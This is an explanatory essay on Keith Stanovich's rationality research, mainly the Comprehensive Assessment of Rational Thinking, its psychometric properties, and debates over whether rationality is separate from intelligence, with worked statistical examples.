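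The philosopher Kevin Dorst uses the same comparison in Phenomenal World, but he thinks the individual choices that drive polarization are reasonable even as ways of handling information. He concludes that society should change the choices people face instead of trying to educate them. Stanovich gives individuals some advice, such as treating their beliefs less like possessions, but he too thinks the main remedy has to come from institutions.

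Science is his chief example. He argues that it works because scientists with different biases check one another, and not because they are unusually objective. Suppose that a reviewer who likes a flawed study's conclusion has a 20 percent chance of finding the flaw, while one who dislikes it has a 60 percent chance. Three sympathetic reviewers will all miss it with probability 0.8³, or 51 percent. Replacing one of them with a sceptic reduces this to

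0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.256

or about 26 percent.

Stanovich believes that many social science departments have lost this protection on political subjects because nearly everyone in them shares the same politics. He recommends adversarial collaborations between researchers who disagree, but fears that there are now too few conservative academics to take part in them.

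## The rational thinking test and whether rationality is separate from intelligence

In 2009, Stanovich claimed that psychologists could test rationality as systematically as they test intelligence. In 2016, he, West and Toplak published a prototype, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART). It combines many of the problems from earlier research, so researchers can see how one person does on all of them and how closely total scores follow cognitive ability across people. The correlation was about 0.7, far higher than Stanovich's earlier writing would suggest.

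### What the test contains

The CART has 20 subtests and takes up to three hours. It also includes four questionnaires on thinking dispositions, which don't count towards the total score. They cover actively open-minded thinking (AOT), deliberative thinking, concern for the future, and the use of emotions to rule out bad options.

Stanovich and his colleagues arrange the subtests by how much knowledge and how much processing they require. Processing here means noticing that a first answer may be wrong and holding it back. The table uses the groups from a reader's notes on the book, posted at Scattered Thoughts.

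| What the subtests mainly test | Subtests |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and processing together | Probabilistic and statistical reasoning, scientific reasoning |
| Processing, in problems with a tempting wrong answer | Reflection versus intuition, belief bias, ratio bias, disjunctive reasoning |
| Processing, measured indirectly | Framing, anchoring, preference anomalies, myside bias, overconfidence, temporal discounting |
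| Knowledge | Probabilistic numeracy, financial literacy, sensitivity to expected value, risk knowledge |
| Contaminated mindware | Superstitious thinking, antiscience attitudes, conspiracy beliefs, dysfunctional personal beliefs |

A question about personal finance requires knowledge but little self-restraint, while the puzzle about Jack, Anne and George requires a good deal of processing and almost no knowledge.

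*Psychometric properties of the short-form CART* (Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2021) describes how the ratio bias subtest is scored. In each question, as in the problem with two trays of marbles, people choose between a small container and a large one. They answer on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the large container) to 6 (strongly prefer the small one). The small container is the better choice in all 12 scored questions, and totals range from 12 to 72. Three filler questions aren't scored.

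The conspiracy subtest works more like an opinion survey. People rate 24 conspiracy statements from 1 to 6, one of which is that somebody has concealed evidence that fluoridated water is dangerous to health. They also rate five statements of justified beliefs, which don't affect the score.

Temporal discounting is the tendency to value rewards less the longer one has to wait for them. The test's scoring for it is based on the interest rates of short-term loans. Suppose a woman would rather have $100 today than $140 in a month. If she could borrow $100 at 20 percent a month, she would do better to choose the $140, because she could spend the borrowed money today, repay $120 in a month and have $20 left over.

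Stanovich told Visser in *Interview with Keith Stanovich (2016)* that people can't fake good scores on 16 of the subtests, because these measure performance. The other four, on contaminated mindware, rely on self-report, and leaving them out hardly changes how people rank.

Stanovich isn't worried about people being coached for the test. A history teacher who spends the year on the Second World War because it will be in the exam raises scores without teaching much history. But a teacher who drills letter sounds because a reading test covers them is teaching children to read. Similarly, someone coached to always consider base rates has become more rational, as long as she also considers them when nobody is testing her.

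### Scores and reliability

The authors gave the full CART to 350 paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 people online. They also gave a short form to 372 university students. *Associations among the Subtests*, the summary of a chapter in their book, describes the short form as 11 of the 20 subtests, taking less than two hours. Scores on the two forms correlate at 0.97, partly because every question in the short form is also in the full one.

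Students in later years scored significantly higher than those in earlier years. Universities may teach some of the mindware, but the difference could also arise because weaker students dropped out. Men scored higher on probability, numeracy, financial literacy and reflection, and women scored higher on temporal discounting. These differences remained after controlling for ability and education.

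The usual estimate of a test's reliability, Cronbach's alpha, was 0.86 for the whole CART. The median for the subtests was 0.73, and four were below 0.60. A high alpha for the whole might seem to show that the subtests have a lot in common. But alpha also rises with the number of parts. For k equally weighted parts that correlate with one another at r on average,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

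With 20 subtests, an average correlation of only 0.23 between them is enough to produce an alpha of 0.86. Because that correlation is low, a person's score on one subtest predicts their score on another only weakly. The weighted total that best captured the differences between people accounted for 30.7 percent of the variance.

### Whether each subtest measures one thing

Tillema and colleagues also tested whether the questions within each subtest measure a single skill. They translated the short form into Dutch and gave it to 185 first-year engineering students. If a subtest measures one skill, students who solve its hard questions should usually solve the easy ones too. A coefficient called H measures how well the answers fit that pattern.

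Suppose 60 of 100 people solve an easy question and 20 solve a harder one. If the questions were unrelated, about 20 × 0.4 = 8 people would solve the hard one but miss the easy one. If only 4 people do, then

H = 1 − 4/8 = 0.5

Researchers usually treat an H below 0.3 as a sign that the questions don't form a scale.

The Dutch version had 12 parts, counting the AOT questionnaire. Only probabilistic numeracy (0.51) and conspiracy beliefs (0.45) formed proper scales as whole parts. Some of the questions on reflection, disjunctive reasoning and superstition also formed scales. The other seven parts did not, including probabilistic reasoning (0.12) and scientific reasoning (0.05), which Stanovich's group treats as the core of rational thinking.

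Stanovich's group can reply that these two subtests were never meant to measure a single skill. The probability questions cover base rates, sample size, the gambler's fallacy and several other topics, and a student may have learned some of these but not others. This reply is less convincing for ratio bias, because its questions all offer the same kind of choice and its H was still only 0.20.

The way the students answered may also explain part of the problem. They found the test repetitive, and an average of 20 percent skipped each question. They took the AOT questionnaire last and scored an average of 97 out of 180, near the middle of the scale, compared with 122 for the American students. They may have been tired and answering carelessly. But an earlier Dutch study also found that the AOT items did not form a scale.

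### A correlation of 0.7

Burgoyne and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.695 between the full CART and a short ability test made up of antonyms, a word checklist and analogies. The short form's correlation with ability was about 0.50. The difference is probably due more to the samples than to the tests, since the short-form sample consisted entirely of students. If their range of ability was as restricted as in the 2008 studies of thinking biases, the standard correction would raise 0.50 to between 0.64 and 0.72.

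The correlations vary a lot between subtests. In Beautiful Minds, Stanovich put them at 0.45 to 0.55 for belief bias, probabilistic numeracy, and probabilistic and scientific reasoning, and at 0.25 to 0.35 for framing, anchoring, overconfidence and the evaluation of informal arguments. They were fairly low for temporal discounting and for preference anomalies, such as choosing an option that is worse in every way because the wording hides this.

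Stanovich and West had earlier reported correlations with intelligence of only 0.20 to 0.35 for most rational thinking tasks. Critics object that the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) is largely an intelligence test. A reader at Scattered Thoughts also felt that Stanovich and his coauthors were retreating from their earlier claim about how separate rationality is from intelligence.

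Much of the apparent change comes from adding scores together. Suppose that each of the 20 subtests correlates with ability at 0.36, that the subtests correlate with one another at 0.23, and that all of them count equally. The total will then correlate with ability at

20 × 0.36 / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.23) ≈ 0.69

because what is peculiar to each subtest partly cancels out, while their shared link with ability builds up. So the correlation of 0.7 is compatible with the lower figures for single tasks, but it also shows how misleading those figures could be about a person's judgment as a whole.

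The true overlap could be even larger. If the short ability test had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for noise in both tests would raise the correlation to

0.695 / √(0.86 × 0.8) ≈ 0.84

This correction is probably too large, because alpha counts anything the subtests don't share as noise, even if it is a real skill that only one of them measures.

Stanovich and his colleagues have several answers to the objection. One is that their model predicts a sizeable correlation between rationality and intelligence, because more intelligent people should be better at sustaining an override and probably pick up more mindware. Another is that showing each person both versions of a problem may have raised the correlations, which could explain why framing is related to ability in the CART but was not in the between-subjects experiments of 2008.

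They also compare the CART with tests of reading comprehension, which correlate with IQ at 0.6 to 0.7. Yet nobody thinks measuring reading separately is pointless, and specialists find it useful to have a word for intelligent people who read badly. The numbers support this comparison up to a point. If scores follow a bell curve and the CART's correlation with IQ is 0.695, about one in six people with an IQ of 115 will score below average on the CART.

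But the comparison is awkward for Stanovich, who argued in the 1990s against defining reading disability by the gap between reading ability and IQ. Psychologists also know a good deal about why some intelligent children read badly. Some have trouble with the sounds of letters, for example. A gap between two scores doesn't by itself show that a person has a distinct problem, and some gaps will be due to noise in the scores.

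In their boldest answer, the authors say they would be happy to find that the CART measured only intelligence. Psychologists could then measure intelligence with questions about risk, evidence and money instead of obscure vocabulary, and people might find the results easier to accept. Stanovich likewise told Visser that he wasn't trying to make a better intelligence test, or one that predicts more than IQ does. This is a reasonable defence of the test, but making it means giving up the claim that intelligence tests miss something.

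The reader at Scattered Thoughts raises the more serious difficulty that anyone with the relevant education can easily tell what most CART questions are testing. Someone who can apply Bayes' theorem to an obvious exam question may not notice when a newspaper story calls for it. If so, the CART measures maximal performance, which is what Stanovich criticises intelligence tests for measuring. The CART's correlation with ability would then overstate how closely ability and rational thinking go together in ordinary life, but the test couldn't show by how much.

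### What a latent factor is

To find out whether two abilities are separate, psychologists often compare latent factors instead of test scores. They infer a latent factor from the correlations among several tests, assuming that it affects how people do on all of them. Each test's correlation with the factor is its loading. If the factor is the only thing that two tests have in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings.

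The noise in one test is unrelated to the noise in another, so it doesn't contribute to the factor. Two factors can therefore correlate much more strongly than the scores they come from. If factors for rationality and intelligence correlated at 1, the tests would differ only in noise and in whatever was specific to each task.

Burgoyne and colleagues used this method to find their correlation of 0.54 between rationality and intelligence. Their participants were aged 18 to 35, and about half had been to college. Ten tests measured general intelligence, including pattern puzzles, number series, memory span and attention control. Four tasks measured rationality: Wason's card problem, conjunction problems like Linda's, base-rate problems with a stereotype, and base-rate problems about things like medical tests.

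Strangely, people who did better on everything else gave answers to the medical problems that were further from the correct one. Stanovich and West had found something similar in 1998. Burgoyne and colleagues suspect that the problems were badly written, since some left out the false positive rate. The scoring may have strengthened the pattern. In the cancer problem, where the right answer is 67 percent, someone who reads carefully and says 99.5 percent is off by 32.5 points, while someone who guesses 50 percent is off by only 17.

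The researchers left that task out and built the rationality factor from the other three. Its loadings were 0.86 for the conjunction problems, 0.57 for the stereotype problems and 0.33 for the card problem. Multiplying these in pairs gives

0.86 × 0.57 ≈ 0.49

0.86 × 0.33 ≈ 0.28

0.57 × 0.33 ≈ 0.19

and the actual correlations between the tasks were 0.49, 0.29 and 0.19. The match looks impressive, but three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so it is no evidence that a single ability lies behind the tasks. The factor mostly reflects the two kinds of probability problem.

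This factor and the one for general intelligence correlated at 0.54, which means they shared 29 percent of their variance. When the researchers forced the correlation to be 1, their model fitted the data significantly worse. After the researchers removed everything the three tasks shared with the intelligence tests, the tasks still loaded on a common factor, at 0.73, 0.48 and 0.27.

What remains might be a capacity for rational thought, or something more ordinary, such as skill with a particular problem format. Conjunction and stereotype problems both describe a person and ask which of two statements is more likely, so people who are good at one may be good at the other for that reason. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge this.

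They also admit that the stereotype problems don't always have a clear right answer. One describes Kurt, a single man who works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits. Going by the base rate alone, the odds that he lives in a farmhouse rather than a condominium are about 332 to 1. But if the description is 300 times as likely to fit someone in a condominium as someone in a farmhouse, those odds fall to 332/300, or about 1.1 to 1, so answering "condominium" is hardly a mistake.

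### How many factors there are

Researchers who used different tasks have found different factors, which is not what we would expect if rationality were a single ability. In *Dimensions of Decision Making*, Ceschi and colleagues (2019) note that earlier studies often found two factors, but usually not the same two. For example, one pair of researchers distinguished accuracy from consistency, while another team separated normative from ecological rationality. In *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Teovanović, a member of that second team, presents their results as evidence against a one-factor theory.

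Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks* (2022), found that a single factor fitted their data best in two studies of 253 and 210 people. But it accounted for only 12 percent of the variance in the tasks in the first study and 22 percent in the second. If every task in the first study loaded equally on the factor, each loading would be √0.12, or about 0.35, and any two tasks would correlate at 0.12. Erceg and colleagues conclude that the tasks have very little in common.

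Numeracy and actively open-minded thinking (AOT) together explained most of what they had in common, 61 percent of the factor in the first study and 75 percent in the second. Numeracy is a kind of mindware and AOT is Stanovich's best measure of the reflective mind, so the weak factor contains roughly what his model predicts. But this leaves little room for a further ability called rationality. Numeracy also depends a good deal on intelligence, so the result can't show how much of the factor is separate from intelligence.

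### The twin study

Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh tried to settle whether rationality is separate from intelligence by analysing data from 1,570 people in the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study (Dolan, 2025, *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*). They had taken tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and pattern completion, as well as a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, the study's only measure of rationality.

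Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers can estimate how much genes contribute to a trait by comparing the two kinds of pair. A simple estimate is

heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If identical twins' scores correlated at 0.60 and fraternal twins' at 0.35, the heritability would be 0.50. The same comparison works across two traits. If one twin's vocabulary score predicts the other's reflection score better in identical twins than in fraternal twins, some of the same genes probably affect both traits.

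Bates tested whether rationality is completely separate from general ability, partly overlaps with it, or falls entirely under it, according to RiotIQ's *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, a summary on a forum about intelligence testing. The last model fitted best, and adding a separate factor for rationality did not improve the explanation of people's scores. Much of the overlap between rationality and general ability was genetic. Bates told Dolan that the reflection test was "a great little IQ test".

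The result is a problem for Stanovich, because he and his colleagues had called Frederick's test a direct measure of miserly processing. On his account, intelligence tests should be especially poor at measuring miserly processing.

The evidence is limited, though, because a study with one short measure of rationality could easily fail to pick it out as a separate factor. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper, *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*, gives the reflection test's loading on the general factor as 0.70. If that is right, general ability accounts for 49 percent of the variance in the scores. Assuming a reliability of 0.7 for the test, which had only a few questions, noise would account for another 30 percent, leaving 21 percent for stable differences that general ability doesn't explain.

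Meyer and colleagues, who had a longer test and a larger sample, did find that separate factors for reflection and mathematics described the answers better than a single factor. Their trick questions that required no maths accounted for the reflection test's ability to predict beliefs and preferences, while the mathematics test did not. Bates had no comparable questions, so he couldn't separate resistance to tempting answers from skill with numbers.

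Shared genes don't settle whether rationality is separate from intelligence either. Genes that help children learn could improve both their vocabulary and their grasp of probability, but a child still has to learn the two separately. The reflection questions correspond to only one of the CART's 20 subtests, and Bates's data don't cover framing, overconfidence or myside bias.

### Life stress and driving skill

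In the Beautiful Minds interview, Kaufman objected that he had found a very strong correlation between a general factor of intelligence and a general factor of rationality in his own analyses. Stanovich replied that his group had never looked for a general factor of rationality because they don't believe there is one. He said that rationality is a formative construct, while this kind of analysis assumes a reflective one.

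He took the distinction from the methodologists Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox. In a reflective construct, something underlying causes the scores:

score on each test = loading × factor + whatever is peculiar to that test

Intelligence is usually treated in this way. If a person's general ability improved, all her scores should rise, and a researcher could swap one good vocabulary test for another without changing what she was measuring. In a formative construct, the scores define the total:

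total = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + ...

Life stress is the standard example. Psychologists may define it by job loss, divorce, illness and a death in the family. A man whose mother dies is under more stress, but he is no more likely to be divorced. Life stress is real even though the correlations between these events are low. A researcher who dropped bereavement from the list would no longer be measuring the same thing.

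Stanovich gave Visser a similar example. If braking, cornering, city driving and knowledge of the road rules all affect how often people have accidents, they are all parts of driving skill, whether they correlate strongly or not at all. A strong correlation would only mean that an examiner could save time by testing fewer of them.

The reply answers the objection that rationality must have a general factor to be real. People can learn Bayes' theorem without getting better at waiting for rewards, so there is no reason to expect the two abilities to correlate. The reply also explains why different sets of tasks produce different factors.

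But if the parts define the whole, somebody has to choose the parts and their weights. A woman who is one standard deviation above average in probabilistic reasoning and one below in temporal discounting is average if the two are weighted equally, above average if probabilistic reasoning counts double, and below average if discounting does. None of these answers is more correct than the others unless there is some further reason for the weights. Stanovich now says that constructing a composite score is one of his greatest regrets, because it suggested that rationality is a single quantity like g.

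The correlation of 0.695 therefore depends on the mixture of subtests, and a different mixture would have given a different figure. Neither Stanovich nor his critics can use the correlation, or the variance it leaves unexplained, to settle whether rationality is separate from intelligence. The idea of dysrationalia also becomes vaguer, because an intelligent person can be bad at a particular kind of reasoning, but there may be no overall level of rationality to compare with her intelligence.

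Accidents give an independent reason to count braking as part of driving skill, but Stanovich relies mainly on theory to decide what counts as part of rationality. He argues that cognitive scientists have already established which components belong to rational thought. This works well for the rules of probability but less well for conspiracy beliefs, which his group counted as contaminated mindware in 2016 and has since reclassified.

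### What could count against the claim

Researchers can test the claim that rationality is separate from intelligence by taking it one component at a time, even though a formative construct can look impossible to refute because both high and low correlations among its parts are acceptable.

For each component, they can ask whether its correlation with ability would be close to 1 without the noise. Suppose a subtest has a reliability of only 0.5 and the ability test one of 0.8. If the two measured exactly the same thing, they would correlate at

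√(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63

The CART's correlations for framing and anchoring are about half that, and those for temporal discounting are lower still. Stanovich says that even for probabilistic reasoning, where the overlap is among the largest, latent factors correlate with ability at only 0.50 to 0.60. By this standard, most components are clearly distinct from what ability tests measure, with cognitive reflection the most doubtful case.

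Training offers another way to test whether rationality is separate from intelligence, because teaching people about base rates or overconfidence might improve their judgment without making them generally more intelligent. Training experiments by Fong and Nisbett and by Morewedge and colleagues suggest that people can reduce particular biases in a session or less, which is probably too short to do much for general intelligence.

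Besides being distinct from intelligence, the components must matter for whether people believe what is true and get what they want. Researchers need evidence from outside the test to show that they do.

### Whether the scores predict how people's lives go

The best evidence comes from a different set of tests, which measure decision-making. In a 2007 study, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues gave 360 adults these tests and the Decision Outcome Inventory, which asks about bad outcomes that better decisions might have prevented. Burgoyne and colleagues report that people who scored better on the tests had experienced fewer of these outcomes, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. Other studies have linked low scores to delinquency among teenagers and bankruptcy among adults. These results are relevant to the CART because most of the tests have a counterpart in it.

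These results don't prove that bad reasoning caused the bad outcomes. People who are short of money may have more bad outcomes however well they reason, and they may also have had less schooling in the relevant rules. Controlling for fluid intelligence with a single imperfect test removes only part of its influence, and the test doesn't measure crystallised intelligence.

Other findings are mixed. Among 299 university students, resistance to cognitive biases predicted academic success beyond what intelligence predicted. But a longer version of the Cognitive Reflection Test did not predict 253 students' scores on the Decision Outcome Inventory. The inventory lists bad outcomes, including some that happen mostly to older adults, so students may be too young to have had many of them.

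Dispositions may matter more at work. In two studies covering 250 managers, those who scored higher on AOT had subordinates who rated their decisions more highly and were more satisfied with their own jobs. Because the subordinates rated the decisions, managers could not inflate their own ratings. However, subordinates may judge open-minded bosses' decisions kindly because they like those bosses.

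There is much less evidence about the CART itself. When Visser asked about its predictive validity, Stanovich talked about faking and coaching instead. He described the test as a proof of concept that still lacked norms and percentiles, so an employer could not tell whether a score was high or low for the general population. He hoped universities would eventually use a finished version to find out whether their students were becoming more rational.
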